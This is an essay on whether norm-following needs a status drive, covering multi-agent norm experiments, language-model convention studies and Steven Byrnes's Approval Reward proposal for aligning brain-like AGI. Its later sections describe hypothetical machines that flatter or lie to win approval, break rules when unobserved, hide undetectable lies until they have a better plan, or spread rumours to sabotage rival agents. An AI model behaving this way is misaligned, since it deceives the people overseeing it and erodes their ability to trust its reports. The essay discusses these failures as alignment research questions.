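4. If the agent fires at a target to which the classifier gives a probability of at least 0.5, it gets a bonus of 0.2 points. If it fires at any other target, it loses 0.4 points. Holding fire brings neither.
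5. The agent adjusts its behaviour to earn as much as possible from berries, bonuses and penalties combined.

If the classifier gives a grey agent a probability of 0.7 and a red one 0.1, zapping the grey agent earns 0.2 points and zapping the red one loses 0.4. An agent that zapped everybody would break even on bonuses only if two-thirds of its targets were grey, so it learns to be selective. It gets no bonus for planting red, but it learns to do so because the others zap grey agents more.

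The norm starts by accident. If agents firing at random hit grey agents slightly more often, the classifiers pick up the pattern, the bonuses strengthen it, and it becomes clearer in later records. Over 20 runs, groups using this algorithm planted more than half the patches with one colour on average. Some groups settled on blue, although no agent preferred it. Groups with the algorithm also earned more than groups without it, even counting the points they lost to zaps. The total number of zaps hardly differed, so the gain came from a change in how agents used them.

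Vinitsky and colleagues found similar benefits in a second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. Agents that learned only from the zaps they saw themselves did better than agents without the classifier, but not as well as those with the public record. The classifier takes a single image as input, so it can only learn norms whose violations leave a visible trace, and could not learn a norm against secret theft.

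These agents received nothing for rank, but each got a bonus when its choice of whom to punish matched its own estimate of the group's view. This comes close to approval-sensitivity, but an agent gets the bonus whether or not anyone approves. The experiment suggests that norms can emerge without a status reward. Agents without the bonus did worse, though, so it doesn't suggest that norms can emerge as easily without any social reward.

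### Practice at punishing

*Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment without that bonus. Eight agents at a time collected berries worth 4 points each. One colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. By then it had usually eaten many others, which made it hard to learn which berry had caused the drop. An agent that zapped another lost 20 points, and its target lost 35.

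One condition had no rules. In another, the poisonous berry was taboo, and eating it marked the eater by changing its colour in the eyes of the others. Zapping a marked agent brought a gain of 15 points instead of a loss. A third condition added a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless berry.

Agents without rules never learned to avoid the poison, but agents with the one taboo did, because the punishment came much sooner than the poison's effects. Those with the extra, pointless taboo learned faster still, and for a while they earned more. When training was divided into ten periods, the groups with two taboos were significantly ahead in three of them, or two after correction for multiple comparisons. Each successful punishment reduced the group's total score by 20 points, but the second taboo gave agents more practice at catching offenders, and chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever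 the rule.

The calculation that social-valuation theory applies to theft also explains why punishment had to come before compliance. Leaving the poison aside, an agent gains 4 points from eating a taboo berry and loses 35 if it is zapped, so it has a reason to comply only once the others punish more than about 11% of offences (4/35). Among groups with one taboo, those that punished more early in training later spent much less time poisoned (*r* = −0.79). Among groups with two taboos, nearly all of which punished a lot, the correlation was weaker and not significant (*r* = −0.39).

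In an earlier version of the experiment (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*), some groups with only one taboo went back to zapping agents that had done nothing wrong, while the groups with two taboos did not.

Köster and colleagues also placed trained agents alone in a room with a single berry. The agents tended to avoid taboo berries, even the harmless one, although nobody was there to punish them. They resemble the woman posting the wallet on an empty street, but the researchers had switched off learning for the test. An agent that has learned to avoid a colour may keep avoiding it without registering that it is alone. With learning on, it would probably have found out that the harmless berry was safe to eat. People may also keep norms in private out of habit, as Byrnes's example of lying suggests, though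 they have far more opportunities to notice that nobody is watching.

The agents in this experiment had no social motive, only points. That simplicity depended on the researchers choosing the taboos, marking the offenders and offering a bounty worth nearly four berries for each one. Someone who tells a stranger to stop littering gets no such bounty. A defender of the status theory could say that the person's reward is other people's respect, in which case the experiment has replaced status with points.

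### Inferring the rules by watching

Agents may be able to learn what the norms are without punishment. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that assume everyone around them is following the same rules and try to work out what those rules are. Their world contains apple trees, a river that agents must keep clean for the apples to grow, and land belonging to particular agents. The learner starts with 68 possible rules, such as a ban on taking apples from someone else's land, and updates the probability of each as it watches the others.

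Suppose the learner gives that ban a probability of 0.1. It then sees an agent walk past an apple on a neighbour's land, which has a probability of 0.9 if the ban exists and 0.3 if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the ban rises to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25.

Each further sighting triples the odds, so the probability goes to 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and, after the fifth, 0.96.

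In the experiment, three experienced agents followed five rules, and the learner acquired most of them within 300 steps, while agents that learn norms by trial and error from punishment can need millions. The learner was least sure of a rule requiring farmers to pay cleaners in apples, because the farmers had to run after the cleaners and often failed to pay. It also accepted many rules that nobody was following. For example, because the cleaners never let the river get very dirty, it concluded that moving about when the river was very dirty was forbidden. By the end it had found 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it accepted were real, or roughly four of about 13.

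Three learners with no experienced agents to watch also converged on shared rules, many of them useless. When new agents replaced older ones, a limit on picking apples survived even when each agent lived for only 50 steps. Duties that applied to a single role often disappeared, because a newcomer had only one other agent to learn them from.

Nobody punished anyone in these experiments. The agents complied because the programmers had built into them a penalty for breaking any rule they inferred was probably in force, whether or not anyone saw. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan say they studied how agents learn the content of norms and left the motive aside, since designers can often simply build machines that want to comply. Their results therefore show that an agent can learn its group's norms without any social reward, but the programmers supplied the motive for following them. In people, something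 else would have to supply that motive, and it could be a sense of obligation, a fear of disapproval or a concern for status.

### Conventions among language models

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict text, mostly text written by people. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether groups of these models, without a leader, would settle on a shared name for something. In each round, the program paired agents at random and asked each to pick a letter from a list of ten. If both picked the same letter, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. Each agent could see its last five interactions and was instructed to maximise its own points, but was not told that it belonged to a group.

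Groups of 24 agents nevertheless agreed on a single letter. Three of the four models, which date from 2023 and 2024, did so within 15 rounds, and groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. In tests with one model and two letters, agents repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it hadn't. Groups of agents with no initial preference between the letters Q and M still tended to settle on M, because the model responded differently to the two letters once it had a history of successes and failures.

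Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always chose a different letter from the one the group had settled on. Depending on the model and the letters, the share of the group needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% (one agent in 48) to 67%. Experiments with people suggest that it takes about 25%.

The agents that gave way were probably not seeking acceptance. Their partner's last choice was their best evidence of what the next partner would choose, so their conformity was closer to informational than to normative influence. To test for normative influence, researchers could adapt Asch's method and compare a model's replies when the agents contradicting it will see them with its replies when they won't.

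Agreeing on a letter is also much simpler than keeping a norm. An agent that chose the wrong letter had only failed to coordinate, and no other agent disapproved. The same doubt applies to children who tell a puppet that it isn't daxing properly, since they may be defending the meaning of a word.

### Norm-following as pattern completion

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, suggest that people decide what to do in much the way that a language model continues a text. On this account, the brain takes the events so far and produces a likely next step. A man who walks into a library in effect completes the sentence "A person like me, in a place like this, ..." and lowers his voice. He need not expect praise for doing so or fear a reprimand. Theriault's theory also relies on prediction, but it holds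 that people conform to keep others predictable, not just to continue a pattern.

Leibo and colleagues still include approval in their theory, defining a norm as behaviour that a conventional and widely shared pattern of approval and disapproval encourages. Whispering in a library is a norm because people generally frown at those who talk. But the researchers also define a convention as something that people repeat because of precedent, so the person who frowns may be completing a pattern too. If so, norms could persist in a group where nobody wanted to rank above anyone else.

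The theory is less useful for explaining where the patterns come from. People like the man in the library also boast, compete and court the powerful, so completing the pattern would lead him to do those things too. The theory also does not easily explain how people resist temptation, when the most likely next step may be to keep the wallet. Leibo and colleagues do not claim that their model describes how people really work, and ask readers to judge it by its usefulness.

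A decade ago, researchers worried that a cleaning robot would need elaborate rules to know that it should throw away a sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. A robot controlled by a language model already has that knowledge and can be told to act as a human caretaker would. This suggests that a designer could get much norm-following from a machine without rewarding it for winning approval. However, the model has learned from people who do seek status, so its good behaviour can't show that norms are possible without a status drive. Developers also usually adjust chatbots using people's ratings of their answers, which amounts to rewarding approval. That adjustment wasn't necessary for the conventions Ashery and colleagues studied, because they got similar results from models without it.

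### What the programmers put in

None of the agents in the table received a reward for rank, but each received another reward that could partly substitute for one.

| Experiment | Reward for ordinary success | Reward or cost connected with norms | Where the norms came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinitsky and colleagues | Berries or apples | Bonus for zapping the kind of agent the group zaps | Chance patterns in early zapping |
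| Köster and colleagues | Berries | 15 points for zapping an offender | The researchers |
| Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan | Apples | Cost for breaking rules that are probably in force | Experienced agents, or the learners' own guesses |
| Ashery and colleagues | None | Points for matching a partner | The agents' earlier choices |

The agents that started from random behaviour offer the clearest evidence, since they can't have absorbed human motives from their training. But they learned norms about berries and pollution, which are much simpler than the norm of keeping a promise. Language models can handle far subtler norms, but their training data came from people, so they may have absorbed human motives from it.

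Agents may also learn to pursue rank without being rewarded for it. In the berry-planting game, an agent could gain by zapping a rival that was about to eat the same berry, whether or not the rival had broken a norm. If the agent learned that rivals kept away after being zapped, it would have reason to intimidate others, and dominance would become a learned goal. A designer who wanted a machine that didn't seek status would have to check for learned dominance as well as leave out the reward for rank.

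The experiments provide even less evidence about pride and shame. An agent in the taboo experiment learns to expect a loss before anyone has zapped it, and social-valuation theory holds that anticipated shame serves this function. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents come closer to shame in one respect, because they incur a penalty when they judge that they have broken a rule, even without an audience. But a number that lowers the value of an action is not necessarily a painful feeling, and none of these researchers claims to have found such a feeling. The agents also had no reason to form an opinion of themselves, so they could hardly have been ashamed of what they were or proud of what they had done.

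## The proposal that one reward circuit produces pride, norm-following and prestige-seeking

An artificial agent might come closer to pride or shame if its reward depended on how people felt about the agent. Steven Byrnes thinks the human brain contains such a reward, and that it makes people want prestige and also feel proud when they keep a norm. If he is right, copying this reward into a machine would produce both the desire for prestige and the pride in keeping norms.

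### A machine with a reward function

Byrnes studies these rewards to find out which of them programmers should give to a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical machine that would learn as the human brain does. He thinks the cortex and several other areas learn nearly everything during a person's life, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply rewards that the genome specifies.

Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) that a brain-like AGI would not care about approval unless its programmers wrote that into the reward function, and that nobody yet knows how to do so. Language models differ because they already learn from human text some of the behaviour that a concern for approval produces. He doesn't expect language models to become AGI, though many of their developers do.

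He sketched the circuit behind human social motives in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). He is confident about the general division of the brain, but calls his specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the groups of cells that the main circuit requires. He guesses that they are among the hundreds of small groups in the hypothalamus that researchers have yet to study. He offers the examples in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* only to show what kind of algorithm to look for.

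### Why the genome can't reward status directly

Byrnes assumes that the cortex learns its concepts from scratch, so he has to explain what connects a learned meaning to an innate reaction. He calls this the symbol-grounding problem. For example, a woman may be thrilled if Jun tells her that Xiu finds her cute but appalled if he names Fang instead, even though she hears much the same kind of sounds in both cases.

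Fear of spiders shows how the brain might attach an innate reaction to a concept that the genome doesn't contain. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to skittering movement and makes a person jittery. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts tend to accompany the jitters, so that later the word "spider" is enough to set them off.

Byrnes thinks that social motives begin with similar detectors for faces, voices and eye contact. When one responds, a person's attention turns to another person and, for a fraction of a second, away from the state of her own body. Any idea of a feeling active in her cortex at that moment is probably about him. A predictor that has learned from her own life what pleasure is like can then signal that he seems pleased. The hypothalamus doesn't need a concept of who he is or why he is smiling.

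On Byrnes's account, innate social drives can respond directly to what others seem to feel, but not to what they see or think. If a woman knows that her friend is looking at a saxophone, her hypothalamus cannot use that information. It also cannot detect status, because people show status differently in a chess club and a Fijian village, and no single sight or sound always accompanies it. Byrnes concludes that people come to want status because admiration usually brings signs that others are pleased with them. The desire would be learned, but people could still want status for its own sake, because he thinks a thought that regularly precedes a reward comes to seem good in itself.

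If its premise is right, the argument rules out an innate reward for the concept of status, but not innate rewards for cues that often accompany rank, such as another person's lowered head. Byrnes thinks that people react innately to someone's height, and he proposes a separate reward for seeing others submit. His premises therefore allow a crude drive for one kind of rank.

### Friends, enemies and high stakes

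The circuit has two settings. One records whether a person feels like a friend or an enemy, and the other is physiological arousal, the momentary jolt of alertness that someone causes. Arousal acts as a multiplier, because it indicates how much is at stake in dealing with that person. Byrnes's version is a set of diagrams, but a simple formula captures the main idea:

reward = *f* × *a* × *p*,

where *f* runs from −1 for an enemy to +1 for a friend, *a* is arousal, and *p* is how pleased the other person seems, with negative values for displeasure. Suppose a man likes his neighbour and his boss equally, so that *f* is 0.5 for both, but his boss causes three times as much arousal. If both look equally pleased, with *p* at 0.6, he gets 0.3 from his neighbour and 0.9 from his boss. If he came to see his boss as an enemy, with *f* at −0.5, her pleasure would cost him 0.9.

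Byrnes is unsure how the brain sets *f*. People who bring us good things, such as food when we are hungry, probably move towards "friend". He suspects that two groups of cells inhibit each other, as cells for hunger and fullness do, so that we never feel that someone is a friend and an enemy at the same instant. Someone who deplores Genghis Khan's massacres and then admits that he was a talented leader would be switching from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend within a sentence.

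In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes divides the circuit's rewards into four kinds, depending on this setting and on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: wanting friends to be happy | Approval Reward: wanting friends to think well of one |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: wanting enemies to suffer | Provocation Reward: wanting to pick fights |

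Byrnes's most original claim is that the timing of the circuit's responses lets it produce both sympathy and the desire for approval. The two seem to need different machinery, because approval requires knowing what the other person is pleased about. But the circuit responds most strongly when another person makes eye contact or says hello, and at those moments she is nearly always thinking about the person in front of her. If she looks pleased, it is mostly because she enjoys that person's company. A circuit that detected only her pleasure would therefore still teach that person to want to be liked.

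The same circuit could make one person compassionate and another eager for admiration. Someone who barely reacts to a stranger across the room, but does react to eye contact, would get most of her rewards from approval. Byrnes thinks many autistic people respond strongly to people at a distance and avoid eye contact because it overwhelms them, so they develop ordinary compassion but only a weak desire for admiration. That fits Izuma's finding that autistic adults gave no more to charity when watched. It fits less well with the later experiment in which they did give more to an observer who could repay them, unless they only wanted the repayment.

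Because one circuit can produce compassion without much prestige-seeking, or the reverse, finding one without the other would do little to refute the proposal. Norm-following and prestige-seeking should be harder to separate, because the proposal attributes both to Approval Reward. Byrnes also predicts that people who are hard to arouse, such as thrill-seekers, will tend to have a stronger desire for status relative to their compassion. He has not checked this and does not put much weight on it, but researchers could test it with existing questionnaires.

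### From being watched to feeling proud

According to Byrnes, people can be proud when nobody is looking because a thought can set off the reward. Someone who puzzles over an important person's remark for an hour, then realises that it was a compliment, feels the pleasure at that moment. Fear works in the same way. A person who closes his eyes near a spider stays afraid because the brain penalises the belief that a spider is nearby, as well as the sight of it.

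Imagined approval is a much weaker reward than real approval, but it is always available. Byrnes suggests that a person might think about how others see him 10,000 times a day, often without noticing. A teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little pride when he puts a pair on, because he imagines their approval. When someone Byrnes admired praised one of his essays, he noticed that he wanted to reread it immediately. He concluded that he had been imagining that person reading each paragraph and liking it.

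Byrnes thinks that thoughts about oneself tend to include how one looks to others, so people identify with whichever of their wishes others would admire. A man may want both to read in bed and to go for a walk. If his friends admire walkers, he will say that he meant to walk but is addicted to a silly book, and if they admire readers, he will say that he meant to read but was too restless.

He contrasts this with a robot whose programmer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following the rules. He expects the robot to learn to want her to notice, and to break the rules when she can't. Approval Reward doesn't need anyone to watch or press a button, because the reward function responds to what the person is thinking.

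The weakness of this account is that it can explain any private pride by an imagined audience. In Riddell's experiment, people were as proud of their puzzle-solving whether or not researchers were in the room, and Byrnes could say that those alone were imagining someone. If people often don't notice the imagined audience, their denials are weak evidence against it. Explaining norm-following by a self-deceiving desire for prestige has the same problem. Byrnes is wary of inventing explanations after the fact, but he also doubts that psychology experiments can test his ideas yet, because he could easily explain either result. That means such results can't give his theory much support either.

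### Credit, norms and prestige

Byrnes regards credit-seeking, norm-following and prestige-seeking as three results of Approval Reward, none of them merely a means to another. People seek credit because it is pleasant when someone is happy about what they have done. They seek prestige because it is pleasant when someone is happy to see them at all, whatever they have done lately. They follow norms because it is pleasant when the people they care about, who need not be the majority, approve of how they live. Thirteen-year-olds copy seventeen-year-olds and ignore forty-year-olds, and a self-declared rebel is usually following the norms of some group he admires.

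Byrnes thinks that arousal determines whose opinion counts, so people want admiration from anyone with whom an encounter feels important. He used to think they wanted it from people they admire. The opinion of a boss one only mildly likes can matter a good deal. His nine-year-old son worked hard to impress his parents but hardly cared about a four-year-old who idolised him. Approval Reward therefore differs from a general appetite for fans, although a person who found every stranger exciting would behave as if he had one.

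Simler, Hanson and others would say that people do all of this in pursuit of future prestige. Suppose a man brings his friend Zoe good news. On the prestige theory, he enjoys it because she will admire him a little more in future. Byrnes thinks the man enjoys her being pleased with him now, and that any later admiration is incidental. He calls the dispute minor and concedes that both theories predict roughly the same behaviour.

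Byrnes's version and the prestige theory could still predict different behaviour when the approval will soon be forgotten. Suppose a visitor has good news for a patient who will forget every visit within the hour, and he can tell her himself or let a nurse do it. If he only wanted her to be happy, he would not mind who told her. If he wanted her lasting admiration, he would gain nothing by telling her himself, but he would gain something if he enjoyed her gratitude at that moment. If most visitors wanted to tell her themselves, that would favour Byrnes's version, though a defender of the prestige theory could say that they were acting out of habit or hoping that the nurse would think well of them.

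### Dominance and sociopathy

Byrnes attributes dominance to a proposed separate "drive to feel feared", which rewards a person when others seem frightened or submissive, just as the main circuit does when others seem pleased. This drive would have evolved because an animal gets food and mates without a fight when others submit to it. He has worked it out in much less detail than the main circuit. If it exists, human status-seeking has at least two innate sources, and a person could have either without the other.

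He uses the separation to explain sociopathy. He suggests that some people diagnosed with antisocial personality disorder have trouble with anger, while others, closer to the popular idea of a sociopath, have unusually low arousal. When *a* is close to zero in the formula, other people's happiness and approval bring almost no reward. Hunger and most other drives don't pass through the multiplier, so they keep their normal strength. If sociopaths don't mind how they look, they have little reason to avoid being pitied. This would explain why they so readily appeal to pity, a habit that the psychologist Martha Stout regards as a telltale sign of sociopathy.

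The account fits the finding that people with psychopathic traits feel less guilt and give less when nobody can punish them. It is harder to reconcile with the fact that some of them want to dominate. In Byrnes's sketch, arousal also amplifies the drive to feel feared, so low arousal should weaken that drive, yet he thinks it may be strong in some sociopaths. Perhaps their drive was unusually strong to begin with, or perhaps they seek control only for what it brings them.

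People who crave admiration but feel little guilt are another difficult case. Byrnes suggests that narcissistic personality disorder comes from an unusually strong jolt of arousal from receiving attention, which would make Approval Reward stronger. If imagining others' approval is rewarding, strong Approval Reward should also make people behave well in private. In the meta-analysis of economic games, however, narcissists gave less than others. Byrnes has a partial answer. The usual narcissism questionnaire measures grandiosity, and he notes that patients with the disorder score no higher on it than anyone else.

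### How people begin to punish

One of Byrnes's readers objected that approval can't explain why people started to enforce norms. If others approve of honesty, being honest wins their approval, but punishing a liar wins it only if onlookers take the punishment as a sign that the punisher values honesty. Onlookers could learn to read punishment this way only by seeing people punish what they dislike. Before anyone had punished anyone, nobody would have expected approval for it, so nobody would have begun. Sympathy for victims might explain why people punish harmful acts, but people also punish harmless ones, such as wearing the wrong clothes.

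Byrnes replied with a two-step explanation. In the first step, people quarrel for reasons that have nothing to do with norms. Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents will buy only one. Beth's pleading threatens to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to see her as an enemy and turns on her. Everyone sees many quarrels like this and learns that people turn on anyone who does something they dislike.

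In the second step, people use what they have learned. Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. When Ella lies, Carol shows anger at her, and Doris infers that Carol values honesty too. Carol expects that inference and finds it rewarding. She may work herself up into real anger or just act angry.

The reader found this plausible but wanted to know how the friend-or-enemy setting changes, which Byrnes has not worked out. The first step could also involve a status motive, because Alice might turn on Beth to make her back down. If enforcement began that way, the drive to feel feared would have helped to create it, even if later enforcers wanted only approval. But enforcement need not have begun with hostility, since the agents in the berry-planting game developed a norm from chance patterns in whom they zapped.

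### What a designer could leave out

Byrnes thinks programmers could and should leave spite out of a brain-like AGI. The simplest way would be to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend", so that the machine never enjoyed anyone's suffering or wanted to pick a fight. It could still oppose a bully out of sympathy for his victims. Byrnes also sees no use for the drive to feel feared. A machine without hostility would lack the first step in his explanation of enforcement, but it could learn from people who already punish one another.

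His main worry is that removing an emotion might damage empathy. In his account, people recognise others' feelings with predictors that learned from their own, so a machine that had never felt spite might misread spiteful people. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suggests that programmers might need to include a very low level of spite, or perhaps include it only during training. Alternatively, they could let the machine learn about emotions by watching people, then find its concepts of those emotions and label them by hand. Nobody has shown that either method would work.

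Prestige-seeking is harder to remove, because programmers who took out Approval Reward would also lose the pride people take in keeping norms. They could keep Sympathy Reward, but Byrnes thinks a powerful machine with only that motive would try to fill people with pleasure whether they wanted it or not, for instance by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. Approval Reward restrains such plans in humans because other people would be appalled. He therefore wants a balance between the two rewards, though he doesn't know what it should be.

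Programmers would have some control over whose approval counted. Byrnes suggests that they could use ordinary software for recognising people in video to select whom the machine admires. They could also decide whether the machine's reward depended on approval itself or on how much approval others were getting. It would be much harder to control what the machine did to win approval.

### Two routes to pride

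Byrnes therefore asks how people come to be proud of one thing rather than another, and describes two routes. On the "person-first" route, Bob might become a proud wine connoisseur because his friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs. On the "desire-first" route, he might simply love wine and gradually make it part of his idea of himself. Byrnes regards these routes as the ends of a spectrum, so most people's pride probably comes from both.

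Byrnes distrusts the person-first route for machines. Suppose programmers make a machine want the approval of a man called Hugh. Hugh approves of many honest answers, but he also approves of some flattering ones and dislikes some unwelcome truths. All the rewarded answers have in common is that they pleased Hugh. If 80 of 100 rewarded answers were honest, a machine that aimed at honesty would have missed 20 of the rewards, while one that aimed at pleasing Hugh would have missed none. Byrnes adds that seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh reacts at once to how an answer comes across.

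Byrnes expects the result to be a machine with "more of a conventional status drive", which would lie, cheat and steal to win approval. Its wish for Hugh's respect would be enough to make it dishonest, even if it did not want to rank above anyone. Programmers might try to stop its training before it learned to deceive, but Byrnes doubts that it would learn to win approval honestly first.

For the desire-first route, programmers could make the machine find confusion unpleasant and understanding delightful. Byrnes describes two ways this might turn into pride in being honest and clear. The machine might come to admire people who share its enthusiasm, and then feel proud of resembling them. Or it might project its own excitement onto its listeners. He compares this projection with an eight-year-old who begged an uninterested adult to watch him win a video game, and beamed when the adult watched,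 even though the adult said he didn't care.

Byrnes prefers this route but is vague about how it would work. He admits that it resembles his own temperament and may look absurdly roundabout. It would not remove the wish for approval, because both ways of acquiring pride depend on Approval Reward. He also wants the machine to care somewhat about real people's approval, since it has to share what it learns with them and ought to respect their wishes. Loving the truth may not be enough to make a machine kind or reliable, because someone who enjoys solving puzzles may be careful about facts but still break promises.

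### When nobody could catch the machine

A further worry is that people behave well partly because others might find out. Byrnes presents this as an argument between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist points out that a very powerful machine could devise lies that nobody would ever detect. Approval keeps people honest when they have similar amounts of power and can shame one another, but people with unchecked power often behave badly, and so do some people who are cut off from others.

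The optimist replies that pride can do more than fear of exposure. Byrnes thinks Lee Kuan Yew stayed fairly sane and humble through 30 years of great power in Singapore. Byrnes also examines his own honesty. He would hate to be caught lying even to someone who wouldn't mind, but he will contradict people in public when he knows they will think less of him. He concludes that he is mainly protecting his self-image as honest and correct. The difference matters because a machine that only feared getting caught would wait until it had a better plan.

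Byrnes ends up thinking that such pride can survive a great imbalance of power, but only if the machine acquires it the right way. His examples are weak evidence for this, since no human ruler has had the power he imagines for the machine, and people may mistake an old fear of exposure for a principle. He also describes a dilemma in which a machine that keeps learning from people's approval may eventually find new ways to produce the signs of approval without deserving them, but if it stops learning from approval, its old lessons may lose their meaning as its understanding of the world changes.

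The design of Byrnes's circuit is another reason for doubt. Arousal, the multiplier in the circuit, measures how much is at stake in dealing with someone, and few people could do much to help or harm a machine far more powerful than they are. If programmers copied the multiplier faithfully, human approval would matter less to the machine as its power grew. Byrnes says that one way people avoid the sting of disapproval is to see the other person as unimportant. Programmers could hold the multiplier constant, but human experience would then be a poorer guide to how the machine would behave.

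## Rewarding approval itself or approval compared with others

Programmers who followed Byrnes and rewarded a machine for winning approval would have to decide whether that reward should also depend on how much approval others get. Suppose several agents work for the same people, and *a*ᵢ is the approval that agent *i* receives. Under an absolute rule, its reward is

*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ.

Under a relative rule, its reward is

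*r*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ − (average approval of the other agents).

Under either rule, an agent gains one point of reward for each extra point of approval it earns. The rules differ when an agent can change what people think of other agents. In the table, agent B spreads a rumour that lowers agent A's approval by two points.

| Agent | Approval before | Relative reward before | Approval after | Relative reward after |
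|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

Spreading the rumour leaves B's approval at 4, so B has no reason to do it under the absolute rule. Under the relative rule, B gains as much from the rumour as it would from earning another point of approval honestly. B would lose a point of relative reward if it helped C do better work and C's approval rose from 2 to 4. If everyone's approval rose by two points, nobody's relative reward would change.

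Sabotage raises an agent's relative reward less in a larger group. Among 101 agents, taking two points from one rival would add only 0.02 to an agent's relative reward. But if the rule compared each agent only with its closest rival, taking two points from that rival would add the full two points, whatever the group's size.

An innate reward for getting more approval than others would be a status drive in the strict sense, while an innate reward for approval itself would be only sensitivity to approval. A designer who copied the human reward for approval would therefore need to know which kind people have.

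### Wanting respect or wanting more of it than others

The 2015 review of the status literature concluded that people want respect. In the working paper *Striving for superiority*, Anderson and Hildreth (2016) asked whether people also want more respect than others have. In a laboratory experiment, students in groups of five answered questions about their personalities and took an emotion-recognition test. They then saw invented scores for their teammates and rated one another's status, supposedly to choose a leader for a later exercise. The researchers told each student that the others had rated her status either 4 or 6 out of 7, and that the rest of the group had averaged either 4 or 6. Afterwards the students answered questions about their mood, self-esteem and life satisfaction, which the researchers combined into one measure of well-being.

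The 226 students included in the analysis felt better when their own rating was high and worse when the others' ratings were high, and the two effects were about equally large. Students in groups where everyone had a 6 felt no better than students in groups where everyone had a 4 (*p* = 0.81), as the relative rule predicts, since 6 − 6 and 4 − 4 are both zero.

Anderson and Hildreth conclude that the students did not care about their absolute level of respect at all. That is too strong, because with about 56 students in each of the two conditions, the data are compatible with a difference of a third of a standard deviation in either direction. The students also had practical reasons to look at the others' ratings. Only one person could lead the exercise, so a 6 helped less if everybody had one. A 6 for everyone may also have meant only that the group rated generously.

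The evidence that students enjoyed being above the others is weaker than the evidence that they disliked being below them. Students with a 6 felt better when the others had a 4 than when the others also had a 6, but this difference was borderline (*p* = 0.051). Judging from the reported statistics, the difference was clearer among students with a 4, who felt worse when the others had a 6 than when the others also had a 4. The two differences were not significantly different from each other, so being below the others may not have affected students more than being above them.

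In their second study, Anderson and Hildreth asked 715 people online to imagine that status was measured from 1 to 7 and to choose between two scenarios. In scenario A, the person's own status was 5 and everyone else's averaged 6. In scenario B, the person's own status was one of seven randomly assigned values between 3.33 and 5, and everyone else's averaged 4.

The researchers used these choices to estimate positionality (γ), an index of how much people care about relative status. It runs from 0, for someone who cares only about their own level, to 1, for someone who cares only about how that level compares with others'. The formula follows from assuming that a person's satisfaction is *x* / *m*^γ, where *x* is their own status and *m* is the average status of the others. Someone who finds the two scenarios equally attractive has a positionality of

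γ = ln(own status in B / own status in A) / ln(others' status in B / others' status in A).

If a person's own status in B is 4.5, this gives

γ = ln(4.5 / 5) / ln(4 / 6) = −0.105 / −0.405 ≈ 0.26.

Anyone with a positionality above 0.26 should therefore give up half a point of respect to overtake the others. The table shows how many people chose B in each version.

| Own status in B | Positionality of someone indifferent between A and B | Chose B |
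|---|---|---|
| 5.00 | 0.00 | 75% |
| 4.75 | 0.13 | 66% |
| 4.50 | 0.26 | 64% |
| 4.08 | 0.50 | 53% |
| 3.67 | 0.76 | 44% |
| 3.50 | 0.88 | 31% |
| 3.33 | 1.00 | 27% |

Average positionality was 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.56), or 0.56 when the question was which scenario would make people happier. This suggests that people care about as much for relative status as for absolute status, but the average is weak evidence because random clicking would produce 0.50. The share choosing B fell from 75% to 27% as choosing it meant giving up more, which is better evidence that many people were weighing the two kinds of status against each other.

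The survey also cannot distinguish a wish to be above others from a wish not to be below them, because scenario A puts the person below everyone else. Someone content with equality might choose B to avoid A.

Anderson and Hildreth acknowledge that two earlier studies, by Tyler and Blader (2002) and by Anderson and other collaborators (2012), found no competitive wish for status. They object that the 2012 study measured the positions people felt obliged to take, not the ones they wanted, and that the 2002 study mixed status with other things, such as performance at school. These objections are fair, but Anderson and Hildreth's own studies also have problems, so the disagreement remains open. None of these studies is evidence on whether a competitive wish for status is innate, since adults may have learned it.

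### Reward signals that depend on another person's pay

People may not want to admit that they enjoy doing better than others, so researchers have also looked for signs of this enjoyment in the brain. Money is convenient because experimenters can hold one person's payment constant while changing another's. Klaus Fliessbach, Bernd Weber and colleagues did this in *Social comparison affects reward-related brain activity in the human ventral striatum* (2007). Pairs of men lay in adjacent scanners, estimated numbers of dots and earned money for correct answers. Each man also saw how much the other had earned.

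*Money motivates* (Medical Xpress, 2007) describes a study in which 38 men could earn between €30 and €120 for a correct answer. When both men in a pair were right but one received €120 and the other €60, the ventral striatum, a region that responds to rewards, was much more active in the better-paid man than when both received the same amount. Activity fell in the man who received €60, although he had answered correctly. The amount itself also mattered, since €60 produced a larger response than €30. The signal therefore resembled a mixture of the two rules.

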